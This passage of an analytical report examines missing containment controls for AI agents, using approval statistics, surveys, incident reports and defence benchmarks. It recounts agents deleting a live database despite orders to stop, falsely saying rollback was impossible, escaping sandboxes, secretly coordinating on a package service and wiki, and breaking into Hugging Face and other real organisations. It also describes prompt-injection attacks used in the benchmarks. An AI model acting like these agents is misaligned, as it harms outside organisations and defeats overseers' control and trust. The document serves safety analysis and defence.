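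Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, however. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command. Some may not have understood it, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The testers had none of their own projects or files at risk. Developers may be more careful on their own computers, so the 13.6% figure should not be applied directly to them. But it is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, because the researchers knew the right answer was to refuse.

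Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it would still have let the other 11% through. Anthropic had earlier acknowledged that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Whether the switch makes users safer overall therefore depends on how many of them review actions carefully, which can't be determined from approval rates.

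Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is useful because it measures outcomes, but people chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. Flagging more trivial incidents in auto mode would lower the share of serious ones there, even if serious harm were equally common in both modes.

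Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the August figures to explain why it was changing the default, so it had a reason to choose comparisons that made manual approval look weak. Outsiders can't recalculate the results without the underlying records. But the figures reflect badly on a safeguard Anthropic had relied on, so the company is less likely to have invented the problem. Its commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt how well the replacement works than to doubt that people approve too readily.

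### How often users switch approvals off

Many Claude Code users reduced the number of permission prompts themselves. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses permissions, and that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure combines very different choices, since someone who permanently approves the command that runs a project's tests gives up much less protection than someone who turns off every prompt.

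Rules for shell commands show a similar problem. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule offers almost no more protection than the first, because the model can run nearly anything through a Python program. The share of active users who had effectively removed the check on shell commands was 48% if these figures cover all active users, or about 24% if they cover only those with a rule. Anthropic does not make clear which group it means.

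An earlier Anthropic study found that experienced users ran the agent with full automatic approval more often than newer users did, but also interrupted it more often. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, the interruption rate was 5% among people with about ten sessions and about 9% among experienced users.

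Anthropic interpreted the rise in automatic approval as a gradual growth of trust. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as it appears in The Greek Courier, the company adds that some users may have been changing a default they disliked as they got to know the product. The rise may also partly reflect differences between people rather than changes in each person. The sample covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

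The higher interruption rate suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent in some way. Interrupting an agent that is rewriting the wrong files can save a lot of work, but a user can't react in time to stop a command that deletes a database in a second. Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of supervision depends on users noticing when the agent goes off course, which gets harder as commands become more complex or several agents work at once.

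A session without approvals can still be protected. Some of the 25% may have followed Anthropic's advice to use a container or virtual machine. The August figures don't separate those sessions from ones with full access to a laptop, though that breakdown would be the most useful number for judging whether users neglected containment.

### What developers say about their own habits

Outside researchers have had to rely largely on surveys. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 how often they approved seven types of action without close review. About 64% often did so for at least one type. The share who often did so for a given type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

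Respondents who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions than other respondents. Among those who closely checked most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking the finished code is a poor substitute for checking actions, because a command that copies a password to a website may leave no trace in the code.

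Respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were less careful about reviewing agents' actions. Of this group, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both what they had heard and how they reviewed actions. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than the others, for six of the seven types of action. An earlier survey in *Cuckoo Attack* (2025) similarly found that 49 of 64 developers who used auto-approve features understood the risks.

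These findings suggest that users give up protection partly because approval takes effort and the danger on any one occasion seems small, and not only because nobody has warned them. But the survey can't show which attitude caused which behaviour, and respondents may have understood "often" differently. The sample also wasn't representative. Wu and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished too quickly.

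The survey also found that 63% of respondents required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% restricted the agent's access, but only 20% logged or audited what it did. Respondents who gave agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards. Yet when the researchers asked what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy, over half of the answers were about limiting agents' actions or letting users observe or reverse them. Many developers apparently want containment and monitoring if someone else builds them into the product.

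Respondents' reasons for stepping in also support the worked example above. The most common reason, which 65% mentioned, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many refusals in a company's records may therefore have little to do with safety.

### Fewer interruptions with a sandbox

If people can't review every action well, a sandbox may help by reducing the number of decisions they have to make. Anthropic's figure is 84% fewer permission prompts. Berkowitz's *Anthropic's Claude Code is Transforming Secure Code Execution with Sandboxing* gives it as "up to" 84% in internal testing, so the reduction for an ordinary user could be smaller.

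Cursor introduced a sandbox for similar reasons. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the company chose this over very detailed lists of permitted commands. In the sandbox, commands could run automatically without network access, and the agent would need fewer interactions with the user to finish a task. Cursor later reported that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to *An AI coding agent that can't run shell commands, edit files*.

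One of the two percentages measures permission prompts and the other measures how often an agent stops, so comparing them doesn't show that Anthropic's sandbox works better. Also, when Anthropic introduced its sandbox, it said Claude Code still asked permission for most operations, so there were many prompts to remove. A product that already let users approve lists of commands would have had fewer.

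Anthropic's study with planted commands gives a rough idea of how fewer prompts might affect users' attention. An 84% reduction would cut a session from 50 prompts to eight. If fatigue caused the decline in the study, users would stay in the early part of the session, where testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%, but they would still approve most dangerous commands. The sandbox helps more by limiting what a command can do after a user approves it.

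Sandboxes can also create work. Anthropic calls its sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and tasks that need the network or the host computer break the isolation. Bypassing permissions requires no maintenance, which helps explain why someone tired of permission prompts might choose it over the safer sandbox, even when the same product offers both.

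Cursor has since added a model that reviews actions its sandbox and lists of permitted commands do not already cover. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it sees. The agent can often find another way to proceed, so only about 7% of chats in this mode include an interruption. They report that some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

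That comparison sets a share of actions (40%) against a share of chats (7%). If each chat contained 50 actions and seven in every 100 chats were interrupted once, only 0.14% of actions would be interrupted, a larger improvement than the fall from 40% to 7% suggests. But the 40% comes from selected customers, who may have had unusually strict rules, while the 7% is an average across all users of the new mode. A fair test would measure the same customers before and after the change, and count both the interruptions and the harmful actions that got through.

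## What incident reports say about missing controls

When an agent does damage, the organisation responsible sometimes explains which control was missing and why. These explanations concern particular decisions, so they can reveal more than manuals or usage figures. The fullest accounts date from July 2025 to September 2026. A few concern products in customer use, but the most detailed come from AI laboratories and a government institute that were testing models. These organisations had far more money and security expertise than Auto-GPT's volunteers, so they can't easily blame a lack of money or expertise for the missing controls.

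### Agents that deleted live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which hosts both the agent and the apps it makes. Although Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told him that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

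Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible." Replit had designed the product without a barrier between the version of the app under development and the live data, and Masad gave no reason for that choice. Within days the company began to separate the development and live databases automatically. It also started work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

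A sandbox alone would not have prevented this, because the agent already ran in Replit's hosted environment and had valid access to the database. Lemkin's order to stop was only text in the conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had interrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours in December 2025. The agent had reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. The engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

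Both accounts can be true, since the agent may have chosen the deletion while the permissions allowed it. Amazon sells Kiro and has a reason to blame the settings, but its account identifies the missing control more precisely. The engineer's access violated the principle of least privilege, and Amazon afterwards required a colleague to review access to production systems. Amazon's comparison with other tools is less convincing, because excessive permissions are more dangerous when the program using them decides what to delete.

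Less detailed reports can't settle this kind of dispute. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public incident database, blames the model for deleting users' files and entire databases without consent. To divide the blame between the model and its settings, an investigator would need to know what access each user had granted and whether a sandbox was on.

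### From a warning in May to a breach in July

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's agents. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and that could reach the internet. The problems started in May, while OpenAI was training new research models in similar sandboxes. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to get online through the package service but failed.

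Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the service. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

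On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other systems. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the package service. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it, and they took it offline. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, but by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

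Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test, and copied some private data and code. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July OpenAI investigated an alert about separate activity inside its own network and stopped the evaluations. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, eight weeks after its team first saw the message board.

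### Which controls OpenAI had left off

OpenAI's explanations differ from one control to the next.

| Control | During the evaluations | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards from its commercial products, including filters for dangerous cyber activity | Off | The test was meant to measure the models' full capability |
| Monitors that read the models' reasoning | Not running | Earlier monitoring had focused on staff's use of coding agents |
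| Outbound network control | No direct internet, but access to the package service | Some tasks needed software packages |
| Separate credentials for each run | Many runs shared one credential | Agents needed it to install packages; no reason given for sharing it |
| Passing warnings to the people in charge | Failed | Leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or its significance |

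Turning off the filters makes sense when measuring a model's full capability, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could do the exercise. But this reason does not apply to a monitor that only alerts staff, since the agent can attempt everything it otherwise would until someone intervenes. OpenAI's later tests suggest that its monitors would have raised the alarm in time.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, doesn't present the lack of reasoning monitors as a deliberate choice. Before the incident, OpenAI was monitoring many of its main training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not these evaluations. It had therefore already developed the technology, and most likely nobody had extended it to the evaluations because they seemed less urgent.

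OpenAI's reason for allowing package installation is also reasonable but incomplete. An internal service exposes a sandbox to less than the open internet does, and OpenAI had tested the arrangement. However, agents that were supposed to be separate shared the service, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to share as little machinery between users as possible. Many tasks might have worked with the setup in Codex's cloud version, which normally goes offline before the agent starts.

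OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. They may have mistaken signs of an attack for normal test activity, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. If so, they faced a severe form of the false-alarm problem.

This decision also makes the communication failure look worse. The team that noticed the message board in May may have worked far from the security staff, but the responders of 27 June had identified the board themselves. Eight days later, the leaders of the next response still did not understand why the board mattered. They fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access and restarted the tests with the agents still connected to the package service.

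The tests also made agents more likely to probe the sandbox. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that spent longer on a task were also more likely to join the discussion. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent. Persistence helps with hard problems, but it also makes a model more likely to try every way out of the sandbox when a task has no legitimate solution.

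### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began by blocking ExploitGym from running, removing the package service from the research sandboxes and requiring the sandboxes to run in small virtual machines. At first it also denied them all outbound network access. Within days it had shut down the research model mainly responsible and restricted access to copies of it.

For the longer term, OpenAI is putting two independent layers of network control around high-risk workloads, so that a flaw in one service should no longer give a model access to the internet. It now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most serious alerts go to staff on duty day and night. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody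 had decided that it needed to be stopped.

OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who must hear about a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also developing tools to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it was adding strict controls "at the cost of research velocity." In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. After the incident, then, OpenAI was trading speed for containment. Its account is consistent with someone having left the controls out earlier to save time, but doesn't prove it.

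### Anthropic's mistaken belief that its tests were offline

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company started the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model trying to solve a hacking exercise broke into the systems of a real organisation. The incidents took place in six runs, or about one in every 23,500 reviewed.

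Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about it. The usual cyber safeguards, however, were turned off deliberately, for the same reason as at OpenAI.

Anthropic acknowledged that several ordinary precautions could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Either company could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, monitored the runs as they happened, or read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

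A month later, Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. From April, as part of a major security campaign, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Anthropic wrote that "What this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners. For most evaluations, it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had finished.

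Anthropic's July account suggests how the oversight happened. Because nothing inside a test range of fictional companies is real, developers can judge it low-risk without considering what an agent could reach outside it. The exercises ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so the company was much better protected than outsiders were.

That fits the argument that companies isolate agents most carefully when their own systems are at risk. But a misunderstanding is weak evidence that a company weighed the costs, and OpenAI's experience fits the argument less well because its agents also took control of a research cluster inside the company.

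The first review was incomplete because Anthropic had used an AI agent to speed up the search for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from tests that also had internet access. In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

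Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. After further analysis, Anthropic decided it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and were reckless in pursuing their task. But it still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

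Anthropic now uses a classifier that monitors its internal cybersecurity evaluations for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes.

Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now follow similar rules. They should keep tests offline by default, check before every evaluation that the test is offline, and confirm that each exercise has a solution. Before testing begins, they should ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision. Anthropic also wants prompts to give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims about the environment that may be false.

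### The UK institute's deliberate internet access

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately left internet access open. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

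Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the unauthorised actions, across nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that it had left online.

AISI says it gave agents internet access to measure what a model could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, and because agents needed to download tools. It had also turned off the developers' cyber filters. The institute had judged this combination acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also says these choices were common practice among evaluators.

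This resembles the gradual acceptance of relaxed safety rules that Willison feared. AISI could have done better, since it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. With those controls, it could have limited downloads to a list of approved sites, though this would have sacrificed some of the realism it wanted. Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing and, given that, found the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising.

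AISI also had no system designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity began. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour.

The agents' instructions were also deficient. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. As with OpenAI's unsolved tasks, this may have encouraged the agent to break the rules, but some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed to solve the task legitimately.

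AISI is adding network controls to its hacking exercises and will require staff to justify internet access each time. It is also introducing monitors that can flag or block actions during a run, and checks to confirm that each task has a legitimate solution. Its sandbox did keep the agents separate from AISI's other systems by using virtual machines, and no agent tried to break out. Like Anthropic, the institute had built a stronger barrier around its own systems than between the agents and the public.

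### A research matter or a security matter

In late August 2026, researchers searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity came across DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Reuters reported that they found more than 15,000 edits there by AI agents, which had used the site as another message board. According to SiliconANGLE, the agents first managed to write to it on 24 May. A moderator began deleting their pages in June, and the agents created backups. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on 21 June, and the edits stopped the next day.

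According to Fortune (2026), the researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had discovered the activity and shut the agents down. OpenAI had not told the public, but it responded in a statement on 5 September, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. OpenAI wrote that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend, "largely as a research question", and had therefore discussed it in research publications and in the reports that accompany new models. It regarded the wiki episode as similar to examples it had already published.

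OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it a day after making the connection. It handled the wiki edits differently, which is understandable because the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, while anyone may edit a wiki. But the wiki's moderator had to clean up thousands of edits and had no way of knowing who was responsible. A security response would normally include telling the people affected, while a research publication can wait until the researchers have findings to report.

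The statement does not identify the control that should have stopped the agents from posting. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, but its dates overlap with the weeks when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In both cases, staff knew about unauthorised behaviour well before the company treated it as urgent. The research label may partly explain this, but OpenAI has not said that the label delayed anyone.

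Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects more capable agents to find more ways of creating their own communication systems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but Anthropic's tests had also produced incidents.

OpenAI responded with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and report such behaviour. It came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, which Fried and Sabin (2026) covered in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Disclosure makes it harder for a warning to remain with one team, but it doesn't contain an agent.

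### Selected cases and self-written explanations

These cases are not a representative sample of agents, because someone had to notice each incident, trace it to an agent and decide to publish it. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and missed a case in its first search. Outsiders exposed the wiki episode. A laboratory that keeps poor logs could have had worse incidents without knowing it. Companies also don't publish reports when a sandbox works, so the cases can't show how often missing controls lead to harm.

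The most detailed reports also come from cybersecurity tests, which are unusual because the model is told to attack something, often for many hours and with its normal safeguards off. Testers do this to measure the model's full capability, which explains little about why a coding assistant on someone's laptop would lack controls. Deployed products have produced many complaints but few detailed investigations. Masad's short statement, for example, has no timeline like OpenAI's.

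The organisations also chose how to explain their failures. Anthropic admitted to both a "misunderstanding" with a partner and a failure to check, though the first sounds better. In July, OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated" and said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. It did not mention the warnings of May and June until August. Admissions, such as the disclosure of the decision to let the run continue on 27 June, deserve more trust than excuses because they make the organisation look worse.

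Outside reviewers have so far examined only part of the evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had set, according to Fortune (2026). The review therefore focused on what the agents did after the evaluations resumed, rather than why staff had let the earlier run continue. Anthropic has since given METR at least eight weeks and wide access to its transcripts, and has allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR. AISI also plans a METR review, but the two organisations were still discussing its scope when AISI published its report.

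## What experiments show about the costs and benefits of the controls

Some early developers said that restrictions made agents less useful. From 2024 on, researchers tested this by running agents on the same tasks with and without specific controls. The results came too late to guide the designs of 2023, but they help show how hard the choice between restrictions and usefulness was.

Most experiments use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Researchers count how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. They then plant hostile instructions in the text its tools return and record the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Fewer experiments measure how long the agent takes.

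### Permissions that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that nobody knows an agent's task in advance. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the tool calls the task needs and the values each call may contain. Ordinary software then checks every call against the policy and refuses any that the policy doesn't permit.

Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the policy permits only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and send the summary to the user on Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes a wider policy. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy to messages sent to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending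 email, so the software blocks the attempt.

The hidden text might also persuade the policy model to add such a rule, so Progent compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P permits, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not permit anything the old one refused. A policy that permits more needs approval from a person or through a setting the user has chosen.

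Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% of the time with Progent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and task success changed little.

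These figures mainly reflect how good the policies were, because the researchers had set Progent to approve every wider policy, as a careless user might. A policy that the model wrote once and never changed already reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Human review reduced it to zero, but the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject any attempt to add an attacker's address. Most testers in Anthropic's study with planted commands approved a dangerous command, so real reviewers could do much worse. But they would have fewer decisions to make, since only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

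Progent makes less difference when the model itself resists attacks. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent can't stop an attacker who only influences a choice the policy permits.

No figures are given for delay. Progent queries a model after each tool call to check whether the policy might need to change, so the delay could be noticeable.

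### Fine and coarse restrictions

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSandbox, their design with short-lived agents and filtered data, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They also used GPT-4o and compared AgentSandbox with an unprotected agent and several simpler defences. The table shows their results averaged over the four groups of tasks.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
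|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 85.8% | 68.3% | 27.3% |
| Stop the agent when a detector suspects an injection | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| Let a model choose the tools in advance | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

The paper's text gives 58.84% as the unprotected agent's attack success rate, but that is the average share of tasks it completed under attack.

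How much a control reduced task success depended heavily on its design. The third row supports developers who feared that security would ruin their agents, since an agent that stops at every suspicious text is fairly safe but fails most of its work. Choosing the tools in advance reduces task success less, but it still removes a whole tool where limiting its use would have been enough. AgentSandbox was safer than either and lost less than two percentage points of task success when nobody attacked.

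With AgentSandbox, success fell from 77.5% to 70% on office tasks without an attack and from 78.5% to 67.4% on banking tasks under attack, losses that the averages do not show. Zhang and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. They do not report how long the agent took, so the results are of little use to a developer worried that the design's several filters and new agent for each task would slow the work down.

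### How much time isolation takes

*IsolateGPT* (2024) reports one of the earlier measurements of delay, from an agent that keeps its apps isolated from one another. A central hub plans the work and gives each part to a separate component with its own language model. Isolation added 30% to the time for 75.73% of the test requests, and the overhead rose with the number of apps a request needed. The paper notes that the prototype had not been optimised, and that an early web browser with isolated processes was about 44% slower at loading a site.

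The test program granted every permission request automatically, so the 30% leaves out the time a person would have spent answering. The tasks were also simple. Ji, Wu and colleagues later tested IsolateGPT and their own system, SEAgent, on API-Bank, a larger benchmark with 52 tools (*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, 2026).

SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which fixed rules apply whatever the agent tries to do. Developers label each tool, agent and database by how much to trust its content and how much harm it could do. The software tracks which information led to which action. For example, a web-browsing agent from an unknown maker might ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent is allowed to open it, but a rule blocks sensitive actions that began with an untrusted source. SEAgent prevents this kind of misuse, known as the confused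 deputy problem, by checking the whole chain of events instead of only the last step.

The table shows the results when each agent received a task as a single request.

| Tools needed | Measure | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Correct tool calls | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| One | Average time | 10.8 s | 22.0 s | 9.0 s |
| Two | Correct tool calls | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
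| Two | Average time | 10.4 s | 34.1 s | 11.2 s |
| Three or more | Correct tool calls | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |
| Three or more | Average time | 15.5 s | 64.4 s | 12.8 s |

In Ji and colleagues' test, IsolateGPT took two to four times as long as the unprotected agent, a much larger slowdown than in the original test, and got fewer tool calls right. It also wrongly flagged up to 18% of harmless tasks as attacks. Ji and colleagues were testing a rival design, so another team should repeat the comparison, but the result is plausible because tasks that need several tools involve more of IsolateGPT's separate models. Someone who tried a system like this could reasonably have concluded that isolation makes an agent slow and error-prone.

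SEAgent was about as fast as the unprotected agent, and in some cases faster. A security check can't speed an agent up, so those cases probably reflect ordinary variation in how the model works. SEAgent was less accurate on two-tool tasks, and its rules wrongly blocked two tasks. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent these mistakes, but it would also give attackers a way in, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

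Results were worse when the researchers turned on SEAgent's memory component, which selects what the agent should recall from earlier conversation. In a separate test on API-Bank, the average time for one-tool tasks rose from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds, and overall accuracy fell from 73% to 68%. The extra time mattered less in longer tasks with several agents. Travel tasks took about 45 seconds with or without SEAgent, while mortgage tasks took 34 seconds with it and 30 without. The researchers did not enforce the rules in those longer tests, so the figures include the time needed to run SEAgent but not the effect of refusing any actions.

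On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% to zero, compared with 0.8% for IsolateGPT. It also stopped every attack that used hostile text planted in a database, while some of these attacks got past IsolateGPT more than half the time. But Ji and colleagues measured task success on a different benchmark, API-Bank. A rule against sensitive actions that start from untrusted text could also block the harmless to-do list in Progent's example, because the instructions arrive by email. SEAgent may therefore interfere with ordinary work more than its API-Bank results show.

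### The delay in a 200-step task

SEAgent's rule checks took an average of 0.00586 seconds in the travel tests and 0.00307 seconds in the mortgage tests. Suppose an agent works through a 200-step task with one check per step. If the slower figure is the time for a single check, the total delay is

200 × 0.00586 s ≈ 1.2 s

Now suppose the agent would otherwise have asked for approval 40 times, and a person needs 10 seconds to read and answer each prompt. Both numbers are assumptions. The person would spend

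40 × 10 s = 400 s

or nearly seven minutes. If the rules can decide all 40 cases, the checks save far more time than they take. Even if people answered in one second, the prompts would take 40 seconds.

Other controls take much longer. The next table assumes that each of the 200 steps takes 5 seconds without protection, or 1,000 seconds in total, and that an extra model call takes 3 seconds.

| Control | Calculation | Time added |
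|---|---|---|
| Rule check | 0.00586 s per step (measured) | 1.2 seconds |
| IsolateGPT, original test | 30% (measured) of 1,000 s (assumed) | 5 minutes |
| IsolateGPT, later one-tool test | 104% (measured) of 1,000 s (assumed) | 17 minutes |
| A model reviews the policy after each step, as in Progent | 200 × 3 s (assumed) | 10 minutes |
| A person answers prompts | 40 × 10 s (assumed) | 7 minutes |

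Much of the difference comes from extra calls to a language model. A fixed rule takes almost no time to check, while a control that consults a model at every step can take longer than the user prompts it replaces. Users can do something else while the computer works, but an unanswered prompt stops the agent until they return, which could take an hour if they have just left for lunch.

A container or virtual machine, by contrast, causes much of its delay once, at start-up. If a virtual machine took 30 seconds to start, which is again an assumption, avoiding three of the 10-second prompts would make up for it. Any slowdown while the agent works would add to that delay.

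These calculations suggest that speed was a poor reason to leave out simple rules. It was a better reason to avoid designs that used several models, especially in 2023, when there was less evidence about how well those designs worked.

### Would OpenAI's safeguards have prevented its incident?

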